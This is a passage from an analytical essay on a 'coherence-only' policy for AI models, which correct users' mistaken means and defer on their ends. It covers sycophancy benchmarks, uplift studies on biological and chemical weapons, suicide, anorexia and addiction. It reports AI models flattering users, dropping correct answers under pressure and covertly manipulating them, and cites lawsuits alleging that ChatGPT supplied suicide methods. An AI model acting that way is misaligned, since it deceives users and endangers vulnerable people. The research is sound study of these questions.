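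In a comment on *The limits of corrigibility*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano replied to Armstrong that a user can test an AI by asking what it is trying to achieve in the conversation. If it says it is trying to make the user value something, the user can tell it to stop. If it hides this, it has to keep telling lies that further questions may expose. Another commenter objected that an honest AI with a biased understanding of moral philosophy could pass the test and still persuade the user of something wrong. Armstrong added that the valet could truthfully say he was helping his employer write a will.

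Christiano's test is more useful for small corrections than for lessons in what to value. Victor can ask why the assistant mentioned the yearly total and check the multiplication himself. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, similarly distinguish rational persuasion, which uses open argument, from manipulation, which covertly exploits weaknesses in how people decide. They add that there may be no clear line between the two, as when someone uses facts selectively. An assistant could give Victor both the yearly total and the price of a night out, but it would have chosen those two from many possible comparisons.

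### Whether assistants make these corrections

The policy also assumes that an assistant will correct a mistake once it recognises one. Researchers have studied the opposite tendency, sycophancy, in which a model tells users what they want to hear.

Recent models do very well on simple tests. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) checked 720 responses for three faults: repeating the user's opinion, retracting an answer when challenged, and accepting a false premise. Nearly all the rates were at or close to zero. The paper concludes that the test had become too easy, and results from harder tests support that conclusion.

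*Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 2,685 false statements in English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba. In some prompts, the user asked directly whether a statement was true. In others, a professor or a student preparing for an exam asked for reading on a topic and repeated the false statement as fact. A false belief is a poor means to passing an exam, so the student's mistake is close to the kind the policy covers. The models pushed back in 65.3% of their replies to the requests for reading. Usually, fewer than half of the replies that pushed back said outright that the statement was wrong, and many mixed the objection with praise or agreement.

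The researchers then showed replies to 300 English, German and Chinese speakers, who rated the accuracy of false statements before and after reading them. Among English speakers, 28.7% of the later ratings were "inaccurate" when the replies contained only indirect objections, compared with 46.7% when they contained explicit refutations. The German results were similar. Among Chinese speakers, only replies that combined agreement with an indirect objection significantly changed people's beliefs, so blunter wording may not work everywhere. The replies averaged about 47 lines, of which two or three contained the objection. If an assistant mentioned Victor's odds only briefly in a long reply about card strategy, he might not notice the correction.

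An assistant's judgement can also fail later in a conversation. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) had a simulated user pressure eight models over five exchanges in each of 500 scenarios. In 390 of these, they measured how often a model gave way without good reason, flattered the user or otherwise let the user's wishes distort its judgement. Failure rates ranged from 26.2% for Grok 4.6 to 64.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, and 94% of the failures they identified came after the first reply. The other 110 scenarios tested whether models acknowledged users' feelings and circumstances and respected their choices.

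Pulipaka and colleagues also tried an instruction to put accuracy first and, with four of the models, an instruction to be both accurate and warm. The table gives the failure rates for two models:

| Model | Instruction | Sycophantic | Cold, inaccurate about the user, or overriding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Ordinary | 64.4% | 5.5% |
| | Accuracy first | 7.4% | 41.8% |
| | Accurate and warm | 24.9% | 0.9% |
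| GPT-6-Astra | Ordinary | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| | Accuracy first | 3.1% | 15.5% |
| | Accurate and warm | 8.2% | 0.9% or less |

Putting accuracy first made the models correct people more reliably, but it also made them more likely to ignore or misdescribe what users had said about themselves. The coherence-only policy requires attention to such remarks, though not warmth, because they often reveal a person's ends. If Victor mentions that Thursdays have kept him going since his divorce, a model that replies only with the odds misses the best available evidence about why he plays.

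The models rarely overrode users' choices, in at most three conversations in any run. On this evidence, they are better at deferring to users as the policy requires than at making the corrections it calls for. But the percentages probably overstate how often models fail in ordinary use, because Pulipaka and colleagues built two versions of each scenario and, where they could, kept one that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one of the eight models, had already failed. Another limitation is that an AI judge scored the results, although it agreed fairly well with human raters.

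Giving way on a fact isn't deference in the policy's sense, which concerns ends. It also seems to come from training meant to make models better assistants. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, examined 13 versions of openly available models at different stages of training. Versions with only the initial training on text rarely dropped a stated answer when the user objected, but every version with further training did so. If the user named an alternative, most of the further-trained versions gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. So when an assistant withdraws a correction, Victor can't conclude that it had been unsure.

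Mistaken users are particularly hard to correct when they have a good argument. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) tested models on probability exercises that came with a wrong suggestion from the user. When the suggestion included a justification that another model had written, average performance fell by 34%, compared with 11% and 7% for two other ways of presenting the suggestion. Victor could easily get such a justification by asking one assistant to defend his method, and then show it to another.

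Agents, which carry out tasks as well as give advice, can act on a user's mistake. *XYEval* (2026) adapts existing tests so that the user asks for a flawed solution instead of stating the real goal. Even capable agents often followed the bad suggestion. To avoid this, an agent has to check the suggestion and then tell the user what is wrong with it.

These experiments mostly measure whether a model holds to a fact that the researchers already know, and provide much less evidence about whether it can recognise an unusual end. To test that, researchers could simulate two users with Victor's record, one who plays to win and one who plays for the company, and count both the corrections a model misses and those it makes needlessly. A model that told both users to fold would miss no corrections, but it would needlessly correct the one who plays for the company.

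## How much efficient help adds to harm against others

Victor's mistakes at poker hurt only Victor, but Carl's mistake about the poison protects his uncle, and an assistant that corrected it would remove that protection. This is the main objection to the coherence-only policy without fixed limits. How much harm the policy would add depends partly on what its corrections lead users to do, because a correction can also end a dangerous plan.

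### When correction lowers the total harm

Carl overestimates the poison, and he also believes that he will inherit his uncle's house, though in many countries a killer cannot legally inherit from his victim. The policy as worded requires the AI to correct both beliefs. Correcting the one about the poison makes the murder more likely to succeed, while correcting the one about the inheritance gives Carl a reason to give up the plan, at least if he thinks the police might catch him.

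A simple model compares the two effects. It is a reconstruction with no published source, and it uses three quantities:

- *p0* is the chance that a harmful user succeeds without the assistant.
- *p1* is the chance that he succeeds with its help, if he carries on.
- *d* is the share of harmful users who drop the plan once the assistant has corrected them.

Out of N harmful users, N × p0 succeed unaided and N × (1 − d) × p1 succeed with help. Help therefore lowers the total only if (1 − d) × p1 is less than p0, which means:

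d > 1 − p0/p1

Suppose, for illustration, that p0 is 0.1 and p1 is 0.4. Then d must exceed 0.75 for the assistant to reduce harm. Of 100 harmful users, ten would succeed unaided. If 50 of the 100 dropped their plans after talking to the assistant, 20 of the other 50 would succeed, so the assistant would have doubled the harm. If 90 dropped their plans, four of the other ten would succeed.

The threshold depends on how many times more likely help makes success:

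| Chance unaided | Chance with help | Share who must drop the plan |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.9 | More than 11% |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | More than 50% |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | More than 75% |
| 0.001 | 0.05 | More than 98% |

Help adds little to the harm from crimes that almost anyone can commit, so a modest amount of dissuasion would outweigh its effect. The most dissuasion would be needed for plans that have almost no chance of succeeding without help, which include some of the worst, such as attempts to kill thousands of people.

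### What the model leaves out

In the model, every success does the same damage. If help also doubled that damage, d would have to exceed 87.5% in the main example.

It also ignores other sources of help. If a rival assistant would raise Carl's chance to 0.3 anyway, his chance would be 0.3 even if the first assistant stayed silent, and the first assistant's help would lower total harm once d exceeded 25%. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, that openly available models were four to eight months behind the best proprietary ones and that it had found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it tested. One company's refusal may therefore only delay a determined user.

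A third simplification is that the people who drop their plans are as capable as those who carry on. Suppose 75 of the 100 users are half-hearted and have a 5% chance of success unaided. The other 25 are committed and have a 25% chance, so the average is still 10%. If the assistant dissuades all the half-hearted users but raises the committed users' chance to 60%, 15 people succeed instead of 10, even though d is 75%.

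Finally, the model leaves out users other than Carl. Most people who ask about poisons are worried parents, gardeners or novelists, and they benefit from accurate answers. A limit that stopped only Carl would not affect them, but real limits are less precise. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic accepts that its cybersecurity safeguards will block some harmless requests.

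### How often violent plans fail unaided

Estimating p0 requires counting the plans that came to nothing, which are easy to miss. Hegghammer and Ketchley, in *Plots, attacks, and the measurement of terrorism*, call the tendency of plots to derail "plot attrition", and warn that studies of completed attacks alone can give different results from studies that also include plots.

START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, examined 121 jihadist plots against the United States between 1993 and 2017 in *Jihadist Terrorist Plots in the United States* (2017). Only 15 of them, about 12%, succeeded completely, which is close to the illustrative figure for p0. Outside intervention was a more common cause of failure than incompetence. The authorities, relatives or members of the public wholly or partly stopped 82% of the plots, and only 16 went wrong because of something the plotters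 did, which includes changing their minds. The University of Oslo's *Foiled plots* describes a similar pattern in Europe, where security services stop most of the plots that derail and others collapse because of mistakes or a change of heart.

An assistant that corrects technical mistakes doesn't stop the police from finding the plotter. Six of the American plots failed completely for internal reasons. If an assistant had rescued all six, 21 plots would have succeeded instead of 15, and the threshold for d would be only about 29%.

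That estimate is probably too low. The authorities learned of more than half the plots while the plotters were still only talking about what they intended, so many plots never had the chance to fail on their own. An assistant might also change how often plotters get caught. Informants were the main reason 29% of the foiled plots were stopped, and someone who can get advice from an assistant has less need to approach strangers. But the plotter's conversations with the assistant may leave a record that investigators can use.

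A plot can also be carried out but do much less damage than the plotters hoped. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) gives figures from a database of plots involving chemical or biological agents. Of 387 chemical plots with an apparent intent to release an agent, 214 led to its use but only 11 caused 100 or more casualties. Of 89 biological plots, 23 led to use and none caused that many casualties. For attacks on that scale, p0 has been very low, though some of these plotters may never have intended so many casualties.

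All these figures concern terrorism, so they provide little evidence about Carl. Many frauds and assaults take no special skill, so p0 may be much higher for ordinary crimes.

### How much AI help adds

Researchers call the improvement that a model gives its users "uplift". Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest randomised trial of uplift in a physical biology laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks of four-hour sessions to complete tasks modelled on producing a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Nobody taught the participants the techniques, and the staff who judged the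 results didn't know who had used AI.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant. On this measure, p1 was no higher than p0, so the assistant would have added no harm even if it dissuaded nobody.

But the trial could easily have missed a real effect, because so few people in either group finished. The researchers calculated that it had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled the results of all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. If a whole plan gained as much as a single task, the threshold for d would be about 30% at the central estimate and 62% at the top of the range. A real plan would also require people to get materials and set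 up a laboratory, which the trial did for them.

The trial's models are also about 18 months old. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks to find out what had gone wrong. One task began with choosing the right materials, which people could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials, but many had also requested wrong ones and then used them. Only 29 used materials and a method that could have worked, and 12 of those (41%) succeeded. So bad advice explains more of the failure, relative to a lack of manual skill, than it first seemed to. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes, so a repeat of the trial might well find a larger effect.

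Uplift is already larger for work on paper. AISI found that non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory protocol, compared with people using only the internet. This would raise a 10% success rate to about 34%. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes another study in which AI made novices about four times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks, and suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for laboratory work.

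A study by Gupta and colleagues for Amazon came closest to testing correction. Some of its 527 non-experts planned a simulated attack with a model's help from the start. Others first wrote a plan using only a search engine, then revised it with the model, which resembles the help the coherence-only policy would offer Carl. Experts then rated the plans without knowing which had involved the model. For at least one of the four types of weapon, the two kinds of help produced significant changes in opposite directions, so we can't infer how well a model repairs plans from how well it drafts them. The model met the study's overall standard for material uplift for only one type of weapon, and it no longer did after Amazon added safeguards. Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the ratings are expert guesses about what would have happened.

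Newer models are more capable. In September 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but couldn't replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. It judged the same of Claude Opus 5.5 in another *System Card* (2026) later that month. These judgements make it hard to rely on the 2025 result, though they don't give a value for p1.

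A large uplift on one task need not raise total harm by as much. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would be twice as high. For total harm to fall, more than 80% of harmful users would have to drop their plans if p1 were five times p0, and more than 50% if p1 were twice p0. The forecast doesn't show which ratio is right, because it covers changes in how many people try as well as in how often they succeed.

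### Whether correction changes hostile aims

The best evidence about d comes from experiments in which people discuss their beliefs with a language model. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024) began this line of research. Its hypothesis was that facts often fail to persuade conspiracy theorists because corrections are too shallow and impersonal. A model can instead respond to the specific evidence each person finds convincing.

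Rabb, Levontin and colleagues applied the method to an antisemitic conspiracy theory with a long history of inspiring violence. They recruited 1,224 American adults who endorsed the theory. Some discussed it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was instructed to debunk it, and the rest were in one of two control groups. The debunking conversations substantially reduced belief in the theory. Hruschka and Appel (2026), in *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence*, similarly found that talking with an AI that argued against people's political views made those views less extreme.

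These results make it plausible that d is above zero. Suppose a man plans to attack a synagogue because he believes its members are plotting against his country. If his end is to protect the country, that belief is instrumental and false, and a coherence-only assistant should correct it. The experiments suggest the assistant might succeed.

But they don't show how often he would drop the plan. They measured beliefs and attitudes, and someone can become less sure of a theory without giving up his plan. The participants were study volunteers, not people looking for help with an attack. Their hostility may also outlast the belief they use to justify it. If the man hates Jews for no further reason, the policy gives the assistant nothing to correct. For an ideally coherent eccentric such as Caligula, d is zero.

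Help may also keep people going when they would otherwise have given up. In Hong and colleagues' trial, participants with AI were more likely to start the tasks, and a larger share of them reached each of 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. This persistence is good in a student, but some plots end because the plotter has a change of heart, and that may never happen if help gets the plotter through the first frustrating week.

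Because p1 is probably rising and d is unmeasured, nobody can show that an unlimited coherence-only assistant would reduce harm. For difficult and very destructive plans, d would have to be so high for the assistant to reduce harm that assuming such a value would be reckless.

### Giving only the corrections that discourage

An assistant can give Carl only one of the two kinds of correction, telling him that a killer can't inherit the house but saying nothing about the poison. If he carries on, his chance of success stays at p0, so any value of d above zero reduces harm.

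This alternative leads to less harm even where the full policy passes the test. Suppose d is 80% in the main example, so that 20 of the 100 harmful users carry on under either policy. Eight of them succeed with both kinds of correction, but only two succeed with just the discouraging kind.

A defender of the full policy can reply that people like Carl may listen to an assistant's doubts only because it is useful, and won't stay to talk with one that refuses to help them. This is possible, but if d is 80% among those who stay, the full policy does better only when more than three quarters of harmful users leave the restricted assistant and carry on unaided. If those who leave get full help from another assistant, the restricted assistant has to keep many more harmful users to match the full policy.

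The restriction isn't always easy to apply, because the same fact can discourage one person and help another. Telling Carl how investigators usually identify poisoners might frighten him off, or it might show him what to avoid. The assistant can tell him that the police would probably catch him, without explaining how.

### Whether a neutral helper is complicit

Suppose the full policy reduces the number of murders, but Carl is one of the few who go through with it. He acts on the assistant's correction and kills his uncle. The uncle's family could still hold the company partly responsible, however many other people its assistant had dissuaded.

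In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin argue that knowingly contributing to a wrong is enough to make someone complicit, even if they don't share the wrongdoer's purpose or join in the act. They therefore reject the kind of defence the company might offer, that the assistant was neutral and never wanted the uncle dead.

Contributors are more blameworthy if they share the wrongdoer's purpose. Their blame also depends, among other things, on how bad the wrong is, how responsible they are and how much their contribution matters, according to *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a summary of the two writers' framework. Someone who acts close to the harm contributes more than someone who acts earlier in the causal chain. Another summary, *What is complicity?*, adds that there is no complicity if the contributor doesn't know about the contribution or the wrong,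 and no blame if the contribution is involuntary.

By these standards, correcting Carl is a serious contribution. The plan would have failed without the correction, and he has little left to do afterwards. If another assistant would have told him the same thing, the correction is less essential but still a contribution.

Knowledge is the more difficult condition. An assistant may not be able to bear blame, and if it can't, what matters is what the company knew. The company had never heard of Carl, but it knew that some users would reveal plans like his, and it chose a rule under which the assistant would keep helping them. It would find it especially hard to plead ignorance, because the first step of its policy is to find out the user's end. If Carl had claimed to be writing a detective novel, the company could fairly say that he had deceived its assistant.

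The company could also argue that it chose the lesser evil, since the policy saved more lives than were lost because of it. Lepora and Goodin developed their account with humanitarian work in mind, where an agency may have to supply a warlord to feed starving people. They accept that this can be the right choice, but insist that it remains an evil. The company's case is weaker than the agency's if the company could have dissuaded the same people without correcting anyone's poison.

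A consequentialist, who judges actions only by their results, may consider all this irrelevant. If the full policy produced the fewest murders, rejecting it to avoid complicity would lead to more deaths. The disagreement is then about whether a company should give more weight to deaths it helps cause than to deaths it fails to prevent.

### Libraries, locksmiths and lawyers

Libraries lend chemistry books to anyone, and few people blame the librarian if a borrower turns out to be a poisoner. Defenders of neutral help often cite this to show that society already tolerates such help. But the author wrote the book for general readers, and the librarian usually doesn't know why anyone borrows it. If Carl described his plan and the librarian found the page that showed what was wrong with it, she could no longer defend herself by pointing to ordinary lending.

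Locksmiths give more specific help because they open one particular door, so a careful locksmith asks for evidence that the customer lives there. A locksmith who opened the door after hearing that the customer meant to attack the person inside would clearly be complicit.

Lawyers are the most promising comparison, because they work on a client's particular problem and often serve ends they dislike. A lawyer who skilfully defends a murderer is dealing with a crime that has already happened, and is protecting the client's right to a fair trial. For future crimes, the American Bar Association's model rules let a lawyer explain the legal consequences of what a client proposes, but not assist with conduct the lawyer knows is criminal. The rules also let a lawyer break confidentiality to prevent a reasonably certain death.

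So Carl's lawyer could tell him that a killer can't inherit the house, but not that the poison was too weak. The same distinction separates the corrections that discourage harm from the others.

The library comparison still works when the assistant knows no more about the person asking than a librarian would. If someone asks which common garden plants are poisonous and gives no reason, answering is much like lending a book, and refusing would mostly inconvenience gardeners. The comparison weakens with each detail the user gives about a particular victim and each detail the assistant adds to fit the answer to that case.

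## Ends that destroy the user

A company that refuses to help Carl can cite his uncle's right to live. When only the user is at risk, the company can't cite anyone else's rights, and refusing starts to look like the paternalism about ends that the coherence-only policy is meant to avoid. But few people would want an assistant to defer to everyone who says they want to die. Much depends on how often the policy's three corrections would apply to such a wish.

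### Suicidal crisis

Suppose Elena, 34, loses her job and her partner in the same week, and late one night she tells an assistant that she wants to die. She says her younger sister would be better off without her and that she will never feel any different. Earlier that day, she had asked for help planning a trip to her sister's graduation in June.

The assistant can correct a good deal here. Dying conflicts with going to the graduation. Her belief about her sister is almost certainly false, because people usually grieve for years after losing a sibling to suicide, and her belief about the future is probably false too. Death may also be a means of stopping the pain rather than her end, and treatment, company or time may stop it without taking away everything else she cares about. The assistant can say this, ask whether she is safe, and help her reach a friend, a doctor or a crisis line, such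 as 988 in the United States or 116 123 in the UK and Ireland.

Suicidal intent is often brief. Eberhard Deisenhammer and colleagues interviewed 82 people soon after a suicide attempt for a study published in 2009. Almost half said they had first thought of suicide on that occasion ten minutes or less before the attempt.

Follow-up studies suggest that most people who survive a suicidal crisis do not later die by suicide. In "Where Are They Now?" (1978), Richard Seiden traced 515 people who were stopped from attempting suicide at one site in San Francisco between 1937 and 1971. About 94% were still alive or had died of natural causes. Seiden relied on official records, which may have missed some deaths. People who go to a public place where someone can stop them may also be more ambivalent about dying than other suicidal people.

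Later research covers many more people. *Hospital Presenting Self-Harm and Risk of Fatal and Non-Fatal Repetition* (Carroll, Metcalfe and Gunnell, 2014) combines results from 177 papers and estimates that 1.6% of people treated for self-harm die by suicide within a year, 3.9% within five years and 4.2% within ten. *Risk of subsequent self-harm, suicide attempts and suicide*, a study of more than 77,000 young people after a first episode of self-harm, reports a one-year figure of 0.26%, with the highest risk in the first month.

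These numbers are less reassuring than they look. Carroll and colleagues included people who had harmed themselves without meaning to die, and about 16% of patients harmed themselves again within a year. Such studies also leave out people whose first attempt was fatal, who may have been more determined to die. The danger also lasts for decades. *Completed Suicide After a Suicide Attempt* followed patients for 37 years, and suicides were still occurring near the end of that period. Someone who is alive five years after an attempt may also not be glad of it. Still, an assistant that took what Elena said that night as her settled view would probably be wrong.

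The policy can also require the assistant to help Elena die, which is worse than missing a conflict. If she wrongly believes that the means she has chosen would kill her, the policy as worded requires the assistant to correct her. If she listens to every argument against dying and still wants to die, the policy requires the assistant to help. Hardly anyone who likes the policy would accept either result. A designer can avoid both by allowing only corrections that discourage the user, as with Carl, but that would be a fixed limit protecting Elena from one of her own ends.

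### What chatbots do when users are suicidal

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's more than 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, according to Cyber Daily's *OpenAI says 1.2m users discuss suicide with ChatGPT every week* (2025). The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* reports that another 0.07%, or 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The estimates are based on what people type, so they leave out anyone who hides a plan and may include some people who have none.

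The best-known lawsuit is *Raine v. OpenAI*, which the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine filed in San Francisco in August 2025, four months after his suicide. They allege that ChatGPT gave him information about methods, offered to help with a suicide note and discouraged him from confiding in his mother. OpenAI denies responsibility, saying that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he broke its terms of use.

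Many more suits have followed. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* covers one in which a mother alleges that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death. In October 2026, the plaintiffs' lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more, one over the death of a 15-year-old. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued the company the same week, though over a variety of alleged illegal conduct. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reports that in late 2026 the San Francisco cases had not yet settled whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible for the deaths.

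If the Raines' allegations are true, ChatGPT broke OpenAI's rules. An assistant that strictly followed the coherence-only policy might do some of the same things by design, even for a 16-year-old, once its corrections failed.

Tests of current models have found few harmful replies but many incomplete ones. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) gave 25 models 718 conversations in which clinicians had written the user's side, with a list of what a good reply should do in each. The best model met 88.4% of the criteria, weighted by importance, and the median model met 71.4%. The models rarely moralised or said anything harmful, but the median model met only 46% of the criteria for calming the person down. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model fully recognised the crisis, it left out at least one step towards help that the clinicians had asked for, though in most of these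 it still offered some way to reach another person.

Long conversations may be riskier. Rein and colleagues also collected 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges each, in which testers tried to make one model misbehave. Eighteen contained at least one violation, most commonly sycophancy. None of these tests can show whether a reply would have kept a real person safe.

Chatbots also commonly fail to ask about risk. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), a model judge gave 90 ratings on whether chatbots had confirmed the risk. Half were "High Potential for Harm" because the chatbot never established whether the user was having suicidal thoughts or was currently unsafe. This also fails by the standards of the coherence-only policy, whose first step is to find out what the user wants.

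### Anorexia and pathological values

Elena's wish to die conflicts with much else that she wants. People with anorexia nervosa, who restrict their eating to a dangerous and sometimes fatal degree, may have much more consistent values than she does.

The psychiatrists Jacinta Tan and Anne Stewart and the ethicist Tony Hope interviewed ten patients with anorexia, aged 13 to 21, and gave them the MacCAT-T, a standard test of competence to make treatment decisions. It examines whether patients can understand the relevant information, appreciate that it applies to them, reason with it and express a choice. According to Grisso and Appelbaum's summary in *Appreciating anorexia* (2006), the patients typically had no trouble with the test. They understood the illness and its possible consequences, and usually didn't deny having it.

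In the interviews, however, patients described how the disorder had changed what mattered to them. Tan, Hope and Stewart called these new values "pathological values", meaning values that come from the disorder. Evans, in *Medical Paternalism, Anorexia Nervosa, and the Problem of Pathological Values*, gives two typical ones: that being thin matters more than anything, even survival, and that starving oneself is an achievement. The commentary *But I Don't Feel It* notes that patients' test scores were unrelated to the difficulties they described.

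Ten patients is a small sample, and not everyone with anorexia passes the test. *Eating disorders and palliative care specialists require definitional consensus and clinical guidance* cites a later study of 70 women, in which 43 had full capacity and 25 had diminished capacity, as measured by the MacCAT-T. But the policy still has to specify what an assistant should do for patients who pass.

Suppose Mina, who is 22, is dangerously underweight and asks for help losing more. She knows that she may die, would rather die than gain weight, and is proud of her self-control. She does everything she believes will help her lose weight, and there is nothing she wants more. The assistant could correct only any mistakes she made about how to lose weight, and correcting those would make her illness more dangerous. Cases like hers are the strongest evidence against the policy, because real people can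 pass a demanding test of reasoning and still starve.

Defenders can reply that many patients are far less settled than Mina. *Agency, ambivalence and authenticity* (Hope, Tan and colleagues, 2013) reports severe inner conflict, with unstable preferences and beliefs, in detailed interviews with patients aged 15 to 26. *The ability to value* (Harcarik, Kim and Millum, 2024) quotes a patient whose mother brought her melon in hospital. The patient badly wanted to eat it, but her hands shook and she couldn't. A coherence-only assistant could help her resist her illness, because she wants to eat.

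But Evans describes anorexia as "egosyntonic", meaning that patients endorse their symptoms on reflection and the symptoms fit their considered goals. Evans uses this against values-based medicine, which builds treatment around what the patient cares about. In one of its success stories, Diane, an artist with bipolar disorder, stops taking lithium because it dulls her experience of colour. She and her psychiatrist agree that she will take a different drug for short periods when a friend notices she is becoming manic. This works because Diane also wants to control her symptoms. If a patient wants to keep the symptoms, Evans argues, clinicians must either return to paternalism or breach their professional ethics. The coherence-only policy faces the same choice with Mina.

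Defenders can also appeal to hindsight. Tan, Stewart and colleagues (2010), in *Attitudes of patients with anorexia nervosa to compulsory treatment and coercion*, interviewed 29 young women who had anorexia or had recently had it. All thought it right to override a refusal of treatment to save a life, and many were grateful that someone had done this for them. One said she hated to think that "just because I said 'no' I would have been left". Several argued that accepting a high risk of death isn't usually a patient's true or fixed view. Most didn't think legal compulsion helped when life was not in danger, because recovery takes some cooperation.

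This is good evidence that compulsion can be right, but weaker evidence that the patients had been incoherent. Treatment had changed some of them, so they may have been judging their old values by their new ones. Nearly all were in contact with treatment services, and the study couldn't include anyone who had died. Treatment may have restored what these women had valued all along, or it may have replaced one coherent set of values with another that was much better for them. The policy allows an assistant to appeal only to the first possibility.

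An assistant could exclude these values by calling them pathological, but that judgment wouldn't be based on coherence. The philosopher Demian Whiting objected that competence shouldn't require the absence of such values, and Tan, Stewart and Hope replied to him in *Decision-Making as a Broader Concept*. *A lived experience response to the proposed diagnosis of terminal anorexia nervosa* reports the further criticism that some assessments are circular because they presume incapacity from the diagnosis. An assistant that reasoned this way could dismiss anything a person with anorexia said about her own life.

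### A preference that reverses before Friday night

Owen, who drinks heavily, plans on Monday to stay sober on Friday so he can cook dinner for his daughter on Saturday. He drinks on Friday evening and is too ill to cook on Saturday. He makes the same plan the following week.

Hyperbolic discounting offers one explanation. The psychologist George Ainslie argued in the 1970s that a reward's appeal rises very steeply just before it arrives. In a formula that James Mazur proposed in 1987:

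Present value = A ÷ (1 + k × D)

Here A is the reward's value when it arrives, D is the delay and k measures impatience. Suppose drinking at 8 pm on Friday is worth 50 to Owen, dinner at 8 pm on Saturday is worth 80, and k is 1 per day. The two options then look like this:

| When he compares them | Drinking on Friday | Dinner on Saturday |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 8 pm | 10 | 13.3 |
| Thursday, 8 pm | 25 | 26.7 |
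| Friday, 4 am | 30 | 30 |
| Friday, 8 pm | 50 | 40 |

Owen goes to bed on Thursday intending to stay sober and wakes up wanting to drink. He has learned nothing overnight, and the rewards of drinking and of staying sober haven't changed.

The reversal comes from the shape of the curve, not from impatience alone. If every day of delay halved a reward's value, drinking would beat dinner by 50 to 40 on Friday and by about 3.1 to 2.5 on Monday. Owen's preferences would then be consistent, and he would never plan to stop drinking.

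The assistant can help Owen most on Monday, when he wants to be sober but knows from experience that he won't be. This is a gap between his means and his end, so the assistant can suggest that he keep no alcohol at home or spend Friday evening with someone who doesn't drink. On Friday evening it can remind him about dinner. If he says that he knows and wants the drink more, his ranking at that moment is consistent, and an assistant that checks his ends only at a single time has nothing left to correct.

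How long Owen holds each ranking doesn't by itself show which one is real and which is distorted. His Monday ranking holds for 80 of the 96 hours between Monday and Friday evening, but if the count starts when he wakes up on Friday, the wish to drink is stronger in every hour. Someone could also say that on Monday Owen underrates how good the drink will be.

Owen can settle the matter himself if he acts early enough. Jon Elster's *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) takes its title from the hero who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Owen might tell the assistant on Monday to order no alcohol on Friday, whatever he says then. If he asks for some on Friday, deference alone doesn't determine which instruction the assistant should follow, so the policy needs another rule. Following Monday's instruction is easiest to defend if Owen knew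 when he gave it what he would ask for on Friday, and if he can still buy alcohol himself at a shop.

Not everyone with an addiction is divided in this way. Harry Frankfurt's "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971) contrasts an unwilling addict, who wishes he didn't want the drug, with a willing one, who would keep that desire if given the choice. The assistant can support the unwilling addict's wish to stop, but it has no grounds to oppose the willing addict's drug use, even if the drug is killing him.

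### Wants shaped by deprivation

Elster also gave the classic account of adaptive preferences, in *Sour Grapes* (1983). In the fable behind the title, a fox can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster thought people often reduce their frustration in a similar way, when they stop wanting what they can't have without noticing the change. He distinguished this from deliberately training oneself to want less, as a Stoic or Buddhist might. He also thought an adapted preference would tend to reverse if the option became available, unlike a preference that came from experience.

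In the fable, the fox wrongly believes the grapes are sour, and an assistant could correct him. If he had simply stopped liking grapes, there would be no false belief to correct. A coherence-only assistant checks how a user's ends fit together and ignores how the user acquired them.

The malnourished women Nussbaum described had apparently adapted in this second way. *Women and Human Development* also describes Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln in Kerala. The kiln paid women less than men for heavy work and never promoted them, and Jayamma accepted this as the way things were. If she wants more money for her family, the assistant can tell her about equal-pay law or a women's union. But if she truly thinks women deserve less, it can mention them only if she asks.

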